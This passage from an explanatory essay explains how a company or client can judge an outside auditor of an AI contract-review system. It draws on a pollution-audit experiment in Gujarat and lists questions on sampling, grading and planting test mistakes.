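Other companies can still borrow the idea. The procurement manager's company could have its AI reviews tested by a lawyer who didn't choose the system, doesn't work for the person who did, and can suspend the system's use for a type of contract. The company would have to accept the lawyer's decision even when a deadline was close.

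### Outside auditors

A small company may have no lawyers who can test an AI system, and a client may want assurance from someone independent of the company whose report it relies on. Both could use an outside auditor, but they would then have to decide whether to trust the auditor.

Judging an auditor is usually easier than checking the answer. The client can find out whether the auditor employs contract lawyers, who pays it, and whether it also sells the AI system, all without knowing whether a court would enforce clause 14. The kinds of evidence Goldman describes, such as credentials, interests and track records, are often easier to find for an audit firm than for a chatbot. Auditors also have a reason to be careful, because they can lose business or be sued for careless work.

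Who chooses and pays an auditor can strongly affect whether the audit is honest. In Gujarat, India, factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Measuring smoke is easier than grading legal advice, but a client could copy most of the arrangement by choosing the auditor and paying a second firm to regrade a few of the auditor's reviews.

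A well-known name is weaker evidence. Outside auditors examined the Centro accounts without correcting the misclassified debt, and Deloitte's invented references appeared in a report that a government department had commissioned as an independent review. A client should therefore ask what the auditor actually did:

- Which version of the system did it test, and on what kinds of contract?
- Who chose the sample, and how?
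- Who graded the answers, and what qualified them to do it?
- How many mistakes did they find, and how serious were they?
- What would make the result out of date?

A certificate stating that an AI system is "independently assured" answers none of these questions. Suppose the auditor instead reports that it chose 100 of the company's 1,400 domestic supply contracts at random, had two contract lawyers grade the AI reviews separately, and found no mistakes. A client with no legal training can then work out that the error rate is probably below 3 per cent and that the result doesn't cover contracts under foreign law.

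The client can also test the auditor. It could pay an independent lawyer to plant ten serious mistakes in a batch of reviews before the auditor grades them. If the auditor finds nine, the client has good evidence that the auditor can recognise mistakes of that kind. If the auditor finds only two, its clean reports are very weak evidence that the reviews are sound.
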